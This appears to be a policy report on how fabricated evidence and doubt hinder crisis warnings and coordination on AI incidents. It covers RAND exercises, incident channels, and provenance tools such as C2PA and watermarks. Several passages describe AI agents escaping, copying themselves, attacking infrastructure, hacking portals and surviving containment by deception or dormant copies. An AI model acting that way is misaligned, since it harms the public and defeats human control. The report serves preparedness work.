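Stockwell and his colleagues also see uses for AI in a crisis. During the Southport riots, a tool that analyses social media located the British towns where false stories were concentrated. In a separate trial, conversations with a chatbot called DebunkBot reduced 2,000 people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and some of the effect lasted two months. But DebunkBot draws on a large stock of known facts about old theories, and hardly any such facts exist in the first hour of an emergency.

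### Harm that has happened and harm that people fear

A railway stoppage in England is the clearest example of measurable harm. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in Lancashire, a picture that was probably AI-generated appeared online and seemed to show a partly collapsed railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's tracks, learned of it at about half past midnight. It stopped trains from crossing, sent staff to inspect the bridge and found nothing wrong. The line fully reopened at around two in the morning, after delays to 32 passenger and freight trains.

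Network Rail was right to stop the trains whether or not it believed the picture. A collapsed bridge could kill hundreds of people and an inspection takes an hour or two, so even a small chance that the damage was real justified stopping them. The disruption came from having to check, and it would have been much worse in the morning rush. A forger can also repeat the trick for almost nothing. A railway that receives such a picture every week will need a faster way to inspect bridges, such as fixed cameras, or it may start to run trains without checking.

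Fakes have also taken up officials' time, as with the denial in Mississippi. In November 2026, emergency managers in Fannin County, Georgia, warned that AI-generated falsehoods were complicating their recovery from severe floods (Focal News, *Fannin County Officials Warn of AI-Driven Misinformation During Catastrophic Flood Recovery*, 2026). Horton mentions that misleading AI content sometimes complicated police work in the crises the Turing researchers studied. None of these accounts records how many hours were lost or what the staff would otherwise have done.

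Much of what people write about the danger is still prediction rather than findings, though the fears are reasonable. Stockwell suggests that fake footage of strikes in the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran may have confused civilians looking for safe areas, and that altered pictures of a suspect could lead a mob to an innocent person. A policy memo, *AI Disinformation in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), calls the power to flood people with false stories during an emergency "uniquely devastating".

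Some of the worst confusion arose without AI, which makes it harder to say what AI has added. After the wildfires on Maui in 2023, thousands of people shared claims that the government had started them with an energy weapon. *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* (Bittle, 2026) reports another rumour, that the federal disaster agency would seize the homes of people who applied for aid. Officials can also cause false alarms without AI. At the end of November 2026, Washington State's emergency agency set off tsunami sirens by mistake after a distant earthquake in Alaska, and coastal residents fled and flooded 911 with calls, according to Focal News' *Washington Emergency Management Apologizes for False Tsunami Sirens* (2026).

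Nobody has measured the most important number, which is how many people ignored a genuine alert because they thought it was synthetic. The nearest figure comes from Hawaii, where two of 207 people (about 1%) took the missile alert for a joke or a hoax. That group was unrepresentative, the alert came years before realistic AI video, and the two doubters were right that no missile was coming. Researchers also don't know how many extra minutes people now spend checking warnings, or whether seeing a forged warning makes someone slower to respond to a real one.

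A fairly inexpensive survey could show how doubt changes what people do in an emergency. Trainor and colleagues contacted people within weeks of a tornado warning and asked what they had done. After the next large evacuation, researchers could similarly ask people whether they had wondered if the alert was fake, how they had checked and when they had left. The survey would have to reach those who stayed behind, who may be the least willing to answer.

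### If the alert were about an attack by an AI system

No government appears to have sent the public an emergency alert about an AI system attacking a power grid or a payment network, but some of what researchers have learned from storm and missile warnings should still apply. People would look for confirmation, and they would find it sooner if the alert went out through several channels, as the University of Georgia researchers advise. Different people would need to confirm the alert on each channel, or the channels would only repeat one another, as phones and television did in Hawaii. The agency should also prepare its all-clear beforehand, which Hawaii's agency had not done.

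Recent news would probably also affect whether people believe a warning. People in Hawaii had spent months reading about North Korean missiles before the false alert in 2018. A public that has read about agents breaking into Hugging Face and a Medicare portal has some reason to find an AI attack plausible, but far less experience of how one would affect them.

Other findings depend on a hazard that people can see or hear. Someone who doubts a tornado warning can look at the sky. In a blackout, people can see that the lights are off, but they can't tell from home whether the cause is an attack or a fallen power line. The blackout would also cut off some ways of checking, starting with televisions and home internet. When a card payment fails, the customer can't tell an attack from an ordinary fault. An urgent message telling people to stop using their banking app would look much like the ones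 fraudsters send.

The tornado research also concerns a brief response, sheltering in a basement for a few minutes. If an alert about an attack on payment systems led millions of people to withdraw cash, the withdrawals could do serious damage even if the attack was minor or had not happened. Officials would want to be surer before sending such an alert, and that would take time.

People can eventually see whether a tornado came. But if engineers stop an attack on the grid before anyone loses power, the public sees nothing, and a successful warning looks like a false alarm. Trainor and colleagues point out that no official channel tells Americans afterwards that a tornado warning was false, or why. If an agency said nothing after an AI incident, people would be left to count a true warning as a mistake or a fake.

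## How doubt hinders coordination between governments and AI developers

Governments and AI developers often can't deal with an AI incident alone, so each has to judge both whether a warning is true and whether the others will believe it and act. For example, if an agent has copied itself onto computers at several companies, a company that removes it from its own machines may soon have it back if the others don't remove it too.

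Suppose two developers receive a report that a training method they both use has let an agent escape. Pausing is expensive and helps only if both do it, so each will pause only if it thinks there is more than a 70% chance that the incident is real and the other will pause too. Each is 80% sure that the incident is real and thinks that, if it is, the other is 80% likely to pause. Each therefore puts the chance of both at 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so neither pauses.

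| Belief that the incident is real | Chance that the other pauses if it is | Chance of both | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | Pause |
| 80% | 95% | 76% | Pause |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | Continue |
| 65% | 100% | 65% | Continue |

Doubt about the evidence makes each developer less sure that the incident is real and less sure that the other developer will pause. A developer that is 80% sure of the incident will still pause if the other makes a firm enough promise to pause too, but one that is only 65% sure will not pause whatever the other promises.

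A developer's 80% estimate that its rival will pause is also unstable. Once it realizes that the rival has made the same calculation and also reached 64%, it should expect the rival to continue. If each were certain that the other would pause, both would pause on the same evidence. Larger groups need even more confidence. If seven developers must all pause, each could be 95% sure that the incident is real and 95% sure that each of the others will pause, but the chance that the incident is real and all the others pause would still be just under 70%. This assumes that their decisions are independent, though, and developers who see the same evidence will tend to decide alike.

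### Knowing what the others know

Economists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), Ariel Rubinstein showed how much can depend on whether a fact is common knowledge. In a version with the two developers, one detects an incident with certainty and its computer automatically emails the other. Each computer automatically confirms every email it receives, including confirmations, until an email gets lost. Each email has a 10% chance of getting lost.

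A developer that has heard nothing has no reason to pause. Suppose the first developer has sent its warning and received no reply. There was a 10% chance that the warning would get lost and a 9% chance that it would arrive but the reply would get lost. The probability that the other developer received the warning is therefore 9/19, or about 47%. This is below 70%, so the first developer does not pause.

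The second developer faces the same problem if it has replied to the warning but heard nothing more. Its reply probably got lost, in which case the first developer is in the position just described and won't pause. The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations. More reliable email doesn't help, because the 47% can rise towards 50% but never reach it. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would still hold back after a long exchange of messages, and they probably wouldn't. But a recipient who dismisses a message as fake ends the exchange just as a lost email does.

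Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin studied a more realistic kind of doubt in a 1998 paper on speculative attacks against currencies. In their model, each trader has slightly different information about how weak a currency is and profits from selling it only if enough others sell. Similarly, each of the two developers could make its own slightly inaccurate estimate of how serious an incident is and pause if the estimate is above some cut-off. A developer whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off thinks the other's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so it expects the other to pause with a probability of only about 50%.

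If a developer sees even odds that the other will pause, it will pause only if a joint pause would prevent at least as much loss as a wasted pause would cause. A developer with a threshold of 70% needs better odds, because a wasted pause would cause about 2.3 times the loss that a joint pause would prevent. This threshold comes from the formula used for the water company, C/(C + L), where C is the loss from a wasted pause and L is the loss a joint pause would prevent. Two developers with this threshold would therefore continue even if both were nearly certain that the incident was real and both would gain from pausing together. The result assumes that some possible incidents are so bad that a developer would pause alone.

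A public announcement normally helps governments and AI developers coordinate because everyone who hears it knows that the others have heard it too. Convincing fakes make announcements less useful for this because a developer that has verified one may still wonder whether its rivals believe it.

### The RAND exercises

Disagreement about who caused an incident can also prevent a joint response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of "Robot Insurgency", an exercise that the American research organization RAND began in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, designed for 10 to 16 people, participants played senior officials advising the US president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts, nearly half of them junior.

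In the first half, participants learned that a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they received confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were now spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories.

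Participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

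The scenario, as Smith and colleagues describe it, contained no synthetic evidence. Participants lacked information in the first half, but nobody was trying to mislead them, and in the second half they could treat the attribution as settled. The exercises therefore show how much depends on attribution, but they did not test how well officials would resist a forgery. A forger could probably do a lot of damage without convincing everyone. If planted evidence persuaded half of the committee that China was responsible, the other half would struggle to win approval for cooperation.

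When participants were unsure whether more attacks were coming, they favoured more aggressive measures. They also identified steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes another simulation, held in Washington that April, in which teams received unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. Some teams played American agencies and others played foreign governments, including China's. They struggled with how to verify the intelligence, and one participant concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. The published account does not mention forged evidence or report what the teams decided.

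### Where fabricated evidence could interfere

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that detecting incidents relies on tests before release and on monitoring by the companies themselves, with little independent checking. If someone circulates a forged internal log of a model escaping, officials may have only the company's denial to go on. The problem is worse with models that anyone can download and run, because there may be no authentic log to compare with the forgery.

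Attributing an incident involves deciding what kind of failure occurred as well as who was responsible. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control. He recommends handling accidents with circuit breakers, which are automatic shutdowns prepared in advance and easy to reset, like trading halts on stock exchanges. For an adversarial system, he recommends escalating measures that officials authorize one by one. An invented transcript of agents plotting together, like some of those from Moltbook, could make an accident look adversarial and lead officials to choose the wrong kind of response.

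The most extreme measures in Gruetzemacher's framework include cutting off electrical power, even if doing so causes catastrophic harm to the public. He leaves detection and verification outside his framework and argues that a response should still work when both are functioning poorly. This is reasonable for a circuit breaker that engineers can reset in minutes, but much harder to accept for a national blackout, because a forger who could trigger one could do great harm. Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic incidents may be easier to verify than lesser ones, which is plausible. But Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, so officials who wait for unmistakable evidence may wait too long.

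Officials also need to agree on when a suspicious event becomes an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for this, and Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes policymakers as lacking a shared understanding of what "loss of control" means in practice. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a graded scale of warnings. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in products in use, Level 3 covers several incidents with a consistent pattern, and Level 5 is a fundamental failure of control.

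Such a scale would help different organizations reach the same conclusion from the same reports. However, the level it assigns depends partly on the number of incidents, so a forger could raise it by inventing a few similar incidents, and a company could keep it down by dismissing genuine ones as fake. Anyone applying the scale would have to check that the reports come from independent sources before counting them.

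Shared action then requires each party to expect the others to act. Developers can make this easier by committing themselves beforehand. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Chinese regulators require developers to have policies specifying what they will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The paper presents these policies as a way to prevent and monitor for catastrophes, but a credible policy would also make rivals think the developer more likely to pause. Existing policies mostly concern what a model can do, and a joint response would also need commitments about what happens after a credible report that a model has escaped. International bodies could prepare some of these arrangements without a new treaty. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests extending the crisis procedures of the Financial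 Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to shocks caused by AI.

Fakes can also disrupt the end of a response. Gruetzemacher expects that an adversarial system might survive containment by deceiving or persuading people, or by leaving dormant copies of itself on other devices. A forged report that engineers had removed every copy could lead one government to restore its networks while others kept theirs shut down.

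### What to tell the public

Governments that have agreed on a response still have to explain it, and false explanations may already be spreading. In September 2025, the British think tank Demos and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre asked 30 experts to work through four hypothetical crises. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes one in which hostile states gradually undermine confidence in British banks. Small but real thefts from accounts come to look like evidence of a cover-up, deepfakes of trusted financial figures add to the panic, and so many people try to move their money that banking systems fail. When one bank then needs emergency support from the Treasury, people take the support as proof of collapse.

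A bank run resembles the developers' problem in reverse. A depositor who expects everyone else to withdraw has good reason to withdraw too, even from a sound bank. A fake video could therefore start a run without convincing anyone, as long as enough people thought others believed it. Seger cites a 2019 precedent, in which false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which remained solvent. The rumours seemed credible partly because the bank's share price really had fallen.

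The other three scenarios involved a chemical attack blamed on a minority through deepfakes, a legal system that could no longer verify its records, and a foreign power that used its control of digital services as leverage. None concerned an escaped AI agent. The experts designed the scenarios to find weak points, so the results can't show how likely such crises are. Seger credits similar exercises with anticipating communication failures during COVID-19, but *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report on one earlier series, appeared several months into the pandemic.

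Seger lists seven areas for government action, including local news, digital signatures for authentic material, crisis procedures for online platforms and official planning for information failures. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that no single institution in Britain is responsible for keeping reliable information visible and trusted at critical moments, so Britain would also have to decide who is in charge. If a ministry, a regulator and a developer each issue a slightly different account of an AI incident, the public may suspect that at least one is fake.

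### Warnings between rival governments

A government has particular reason to doubt a rival's warning, because the rival may benefit from the response it calls for. If one country tells another that a type of model is dangerous and should be switched off, the second may suspect the first of trying to slow it down. Suppose officials put the chance of an incident at 5% before the warning, and a real incident would lead to such a warning 80% of the time. If an ally would send the same warning only 1% of the time when there was no incident, its warning should leave them 81% sure. If a rival would do so 20% of the time, its warning should leave them only 17% sure.

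Rivals doubted one another's warnings before synthetic media existed, and they still do when no fake is involved. In March 2024, the United States warned Russia, privately and through a public embassy notice, that extremists might attack large gatherings in Moscow. On 19 March, President Vladimir Putin described such Western statements as blackmail intended to frighten Russians. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near the city. The head of Russia's security service later said the American information had been general and that his agency had responded to it, so officials may have taken the warning more seriously than Putin's speech suggested.

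A sender can make a warning more believable by including something a liar would be less likely to say. A government that admits its own country's model has escaped embarrasses itself, so it gains less from lying than one that accuses the recipient's model. The sender can also give details that the recipient can check on its own networks, such as the internet addresses the escaped model is using. But those details may reveal which networks the sender watches or how its most advanced models work, which rivals want to hide from each other.

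The United States and China have begun to set up a way to warn each other about AI incidents. On 20 September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that his country had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). According to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), the talks covered uncontrolled agents and the use of AI by terrorists or other groups for cyber or biological attacks. Bessent thought Beijing had become more concerned after a Chinese model, Kimi, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

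Both governments announced an agreement later that week, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they would create a channel for AI-related incidents and hold another round of talks in November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that by November they were also planning to exchange good practice in testing advanced models. This exchange could matter as much as the channel, since engineers who have tested models in similar ways will find it easier to judge each other's evidence.

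According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announcement described a channel for "SI incidents", using the abbreviation of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the announcement by China's State Council referred to "AI incidents". The difference may be only branding. But if American officials think the channel covers only the most powerful models and Chinese officials think it covers any AI system, one side could regard the other's failure to report a lesser incident as concealment.

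In mid-November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would require a warning or what the recipient should do next. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Zhang and colleagues explain that China's guidelines for generative AI have four levels of severity, but these do not correspond to the levels that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed in the United States. The sender and recipient of a warning could therefore interpret "Level 3" differently.

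*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that mistrust is a further obstacle. The two countries are competing to build the best models, and there have been accusations of AI theft. According to Brown, China's spy chief warned in September that AI could be used for "cognitive" warfare against the government. Some Chinese officials may therefore see an alarming American message about AI as part of such warfare.

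Even a perfectly secure hotline establishes only who sent a message. The sender could still be lying or have been deceived by a forgery. Regular use would help the recipient judge whether the sender is lying, because a government that has sent ten accurate reports of minor incidents has a track record. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The operators of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow sent each other written test messages every hour.

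### How much private channels help

Viral fakes arguably have little effect on coordination between governments and AI developers, because governments have intelligence agencies, developers have their own logs, and their security teams can phone each other. No one seems to have documented a case in which synthetic media stopped a government and a developer from cooperating on an AI incident.

The objection is strong when the people involved can test the claim themselves, as Services Australia did, or have their own records, as Hugging Face did. A fake video on social media would not have changed the result of that test or those records.

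A confidential channel gives less assurance when it carries only one party's account. A classified briefing about an AI system's escape may rest entirely on what the developer has told officials, and secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to notice a mistake. Participants in the RAND exercises recognized that the US government would need information from the companies that own the affected networks, and that most AI experts work in the private sector. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, also concluded that the federal government needs to get better at detecting and analysing AI risks.

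The right channel may not exist when someone needs it. OpenAI's warning to Australia went to a public inbox. Hugging Face could not have called the developer behind the attack it suffered, because it did not yet know which developer that was. A small company or a volunteer who maintains free software is even less likely to have a contact in government.

Forgers can also reach people directly. A US State Department cable in July 2025 reported that someone had used AI to impersonate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in Signal messages to three foreign ministers. The attempts apparently failed, and a dedicated government line would be much harder to imitate than an ordinary messaging app, but officials in a hurry often use whatever is on their phones. In one of the RAND exercises, participants pointed out that a widespread AI agent would probably have compromised normal telecommunications anyway,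 and they wanted a separate system they could trust. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues work, has a project called CATALINK to build a resilient system for countries to communicate in a crisis.

Private channels are also less useful for creating common knowledge. If an agency warns five developers separately and forbids them to discuss the warning, each may believe it without knowing whether the others have received it. A joint call would solve this for the five companies if each could verify who else was on the line. But others whose cooperation they might need, such as cloud providers, foreign regulators and the public, would still have to rely on a public statement.

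## Proving where a record came from

Companies and governments that rely on a public statement about an AI incident need to know who issued it and whether anyone has changed it since. For that they need provenance, a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it has changed. A detector can't establish either fact, because it only estimates whether AI made a file. Provenance works best if the record begins when the file is created, so anyone who may have to prove what an AI system did should set up this record-keeping before anything goes wrong.

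### How a signed record works

Suppose the water company's control software keeps a log of every command to the pumps, and the company wants outsiders to be able to check it. Every midnight the software and the company take these steps:

1. The software runs the log through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, the hash. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one digit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the first.
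2. The software computes a signature from the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the company holds.
3. It sends the hash to a timestamping service that another organization runs. The service adds the current time and signs the two together with its own private key.
4. The company releases the log with both signatures. Anyone can compute the hash again and check the signatures with the matching public keys, which can verify a signature but not create one.

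A successful check shows that somebody with the company's private key signed exactly this file, and that the file existed by the stated time. The check fails if even one character has changed since signing.

A successful check does not show that the log was true when the software signed it. If an intruder had fed the software false readings, the company would have signed a false log and its signature would still be valid. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, likewise argue that a valid record for a picture can help show how the file was handled without establishing that the event in it took place. A signature also identifies a key rather than a person, so a thief who copies the key can sign as the company.

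The timestamp shows that the log existed by that time, but the log could be much older. To show that it isn't, the signer must include something that nobody could have known earlier, much as a newspaper in a photograph shows that the picture is no older than the paper.

A timestamp is most useful when a company investigates late, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach. If a developer sends the hash of an agent's log to an outside service on the day of the incident, it can show weeks later that nobody has edited the log since. The developer can do this without revealing the log's contents.

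### Content Credentials

The main standard for signing pictures, sound and video comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Sony and OpenAI. A camera or program attaches a signed list of statements, called Content Credentials, to a file, describing what made it, when, and how it was edited. OpenAI's *Content provenance* shows a sample result for an image from the company's generator, which gives the issuer, the model and the time of generation to the second.

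The credentials are easy to lose because they are stored alongside the picture rather than in it. A screenshot doesn't copy them, and WhatsApp strips such data by default, according to Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Jia and colleagues define a signal's durability as the probability that it survives the route a file takes. If each forwarding preserved the credentials 90% of the time, they would survive five forwardings only 59% of the time.

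Provenance data can also be false. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, showed an AI-generated picture that a public checking tool accepted as an unedited phone photograph.

Forged signatures matter more when fewer honest people sign their pictures. If 90% of genuine pictures and 1% of fakes have valid signatures, a signature has a likelihood ratio of 90, which is strong evidence that a picture is genuine. If only 1% of genuine pictures have them and the forgery rate stays the same, the ratio is 1, so a signature provides no evidence either way.

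Few pictures carry credentials so far, although C2PA (2026) counts more than 6,000 organizations as members and affiliates with live applications. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, reports in *C2PA content credentials* that only 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) its crawler had fetched by July 2026 had a C2PA record. Wersényi (2026) also found, in *Content Credentials*, that only a few devices and applications supported the system.

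Part of the reason is a muddled start. Leica and Nikon began adding support for the C2PA standard to cameras in 2022. When Samsung brought it to its Galaxy S25 phones in 2025, it signed only pictures edited with its AI tools, not ordinary photographs. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) criticised this. Google's Pixel phones now sign photographs, and TikTok joined the C2PA steering committee in July 2026. Sony has opened its service to individual photographers, who must buy a licence, according to Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*.

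### Apple's signed negative

Apple introduced a separate system with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Gregory (2026) describes how it works in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* He is from WITNESS, a human-rights group that began building tools for trustworthy video about 15 years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from Syria as false.

Each camera sensor creates its own private key in the factory and never releases it. When the user switches to a special mode, the camera restarts, and the sensor signs the raw picture before any software can touch it. The signed data include the earliest time the user could have taken the picture, and the phone soon adds the latest possible time. If the user later wants to use the picture as proof, Apple's servers check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable image and sign the result. All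 such images carry the same Apple signature, so the signature does not identify the photographer.

Signing a photo at the sensor can authenticate only the light that reached it. Developers objected that somebody could photograph a fake picture on a screen, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). The article says Apple checks for signs of fraud but has not said whether it looks for this trick. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* does check whether the subject was a real, three-dimensional scene, though only for still pictures.

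This problem is worse for AI incidents because much of the evidence exists only on a screen. An honest user who photographs a chatbot's dangerous reply is doing the same thing as someone who photographs a fake one, so a test for flat surfaces would flag both photographs. Without the test, the signature would prove only that the screen showed those words, and the user could have edited the page before taking the photograph.

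### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, slightly alters pixels or sound in ways people don't notice but matching software can find. Google's image generators add it, which is how the delivery-app hoaxer's badge was identified as AI-generated. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026). A watermark holds less information than Content Credentials but is more likely to survive a screenshot.

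Heavy cropping or compression can destroy a watermark. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have shown that an attacker can also remove watermarks on purpose. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer can avoid the safeguards of a hosted service. So the absence of a watermark is weak evidence that a picture is genuine.

Finding a watermark does not prove that a picture is fake, either. According to OpenAI, a positive result means that one of its tools probably processed the file, but it does not show how much of the file the tool made. The amateur investigators who sharpened the FBI's genuine photographs of the suspect in the Charlie Kirk shooting could have added a watermark in doing so. Anyone who wanted to dismiss such a photograph could then point to the watermark.

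Text is harder to mark. In October 2026, OpenAI began watermarking ChatGPT's text in the European Union with a method it calls textGrain. A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, at random from a list of likely candidates. textGrain uses a secret key to slightly shift the candidates' odds at every step, and a detector with the same key checks whether the text follows the resulting pattern more often than it would by chance.

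OpenAI set its detector to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake. At that setting, it caught 69% of marked passages in Spanish, the best of 24 languages, and 42% in Romanian, the worst, although OpenAI can strengthen a weak mark. For a Spanish passage that had a 50% chance of being written by ChatGPT before the test, the chance rises to about 99% if the detector flags it and falls to 24% if it doesn't. The mark is unreliable in short passages and in code.

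The watermark would support a user's claim that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice, because a genuine transcript should contain the mark and a reply typed by a forger should not. The mark would survive copying because it lies in the choice of words. But a forger could ask ChatGPT to write the dangerous reply as fiction and get the same mark. OpenAI also limits its text detector to approved organizations, such as research institutions, so an ordinary user could not run the test.

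### What the law requires

Lawmakers in Europe and California have concentrated on identifying AI content rather than on helping people prove that a recording is genuine.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires AI providers to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems generate so that software can recognize it as AI-generated. Organizations that use these systems must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Darapaneni and colleagues give the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of turnover.

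Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Companies that don't sign must convince regulators that their own methods are adequate. The voluntary code does not require watermarks in computer code or in text shorter than about 150 English words, so many chatbot replies would be exempt.

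California's law also took effect on 2 August. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explained that the law required the largest AI services to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that on 30 September the state rewrote the law and dropped the threshold of one million monthly users, so it now covers any generative AI system publicly accessible in California.

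An earlier amendment by the California Legislature does more for genuine recordings. From 1 January 2027, it requires large platforms to detect provenance data in what people post. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones would have to give users the option of including a hidden mark in their recordings, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. None of these rules requires a company to sign its agents' logs.

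### Who loses when most recordings are signed

Darapaneni and colleagues used Bayes' rule to work out what would happen to belief if signing became common. They wrote about political recordings, but the formula applies to any kind. Let π be the share of all recordings that are synthetic and c the share of genuine ones that carry a signature. A detector catches a share s of the fakes and wrongly flags a share f of the genuine recordings. If an unsigned recording passes the detector, the probability that it is genuine is

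(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

The numerator is the share of all recordings that are genuine, unsigned and not flagged, and the denominator adds the fakes that the detector misses. The next table assumes that 30% of recordings are synthetic and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones.

| Genuine recordings that carry a signature | Belief in an unsigned one if the detector catches 90% of fakes | Belief if it catches 70% |
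|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 88% |
| 50% | 92% | 79% |
| 90% | 69% | 42% |
| 99% | 18% | 7% |

Fakes are equally common in every row. Unsigned recordings become less believable because most of the genuine ones are now signed. The model assumes that signatures cannot be forged, so nobody can plausibly call a signed recording fake. Darapaneni and colleagues regard this as how provenance is supposed to work, because it gives people a reason to sign. They also acknowledge that real viewers may not revise their beliefs as the formula prescribes.

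Some people can't respond to an incentive to sign their recordings. A bystander with an old phone has no way to sign, and someone with a newer phone may not think to restart the camera in a special mode while a delivery robot is hitting a cyclist. Others may sign a video and then send it through an app that removes the signature. A whistleblower may avoid signing for fear of being identified. Apple's shared signature reduces that risk, though developers pointed out on InfoQ that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's servers.

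A careful reader could treat these people more fairly by asking how often people in the sender's position sign their recordings. If 90% of all genuine recordings carry a signature but none from old phones do, an unsigned video known to have come from an old phone deserves 96% confidence, not 69%. But forgers can also claim to own old phones, so the sender would have to prove it, perhaps by letting someone examine the device.

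Signatures are so rare in IPTC's sample that the lack of one is almost no reason to doubt a recording today. The danger is that people will start treating unsigned recordings as suspicious long before most honest people can sign theirs.

### How labels affect unlabelled content

Labels on AI content could make everything without a label look genuine. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect with fact-checks in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In an experiment with 5,271 Americans, they attached warnings to some false headlines. Compared with a control group, participants believed those headlines a little less but believed the false headlines without warnings more, apparently because they assumed someone had checked the unmarked ones. In a second experiment, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

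Those warnings concerned accuracy, and AI labels concern origin, so the effect may not fully carry over. Wolf and colleagues found that labelled AI videos also made people doubt later videos that had no label. Viewers who think a platform labels every AI video have reason to trust the rest, while those who think it misses many may reasonably take each label as a reminder of how common fakes are.

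Labels can also make people doubt true statements. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported that an AI label lowered belief in both true and false headlines. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label calling the headlines false. A label could likewise make people doubt an accurate warning that an AI system wrote, like OpenAI's email to Services Australia.

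For *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Kevin Feng and colleagues showed social media posts to 595 people in the United States and Britain. Provenance records helped participants recognize deceptive pictures, but an incomplete or invalid record sometimes led them to disbelieve honest ones. Ordinary editing and reposting can damage a record, so a platform that displays "invalid" beside a genuine warning may do more harm than one that displays nothing.

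A label may not stop a false alarm either. Wu and colleagues describe a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, China. It carried an AI label, but the authorities still detained the person who published it.

### Transcripts and logs

None of these systems was designed for chatbot conversations or agent logs. A user who reads a chatbot's reply in a browser can be confident that it came from the provider, because the browser checks the site's certificate. But the user can't prove this to anyone else, even with a complete recording of the encrypted traffic. Once the connection is open, the browser and the provider's server protect their messages with the same secret keys, so the user could have forged the provider's messages.

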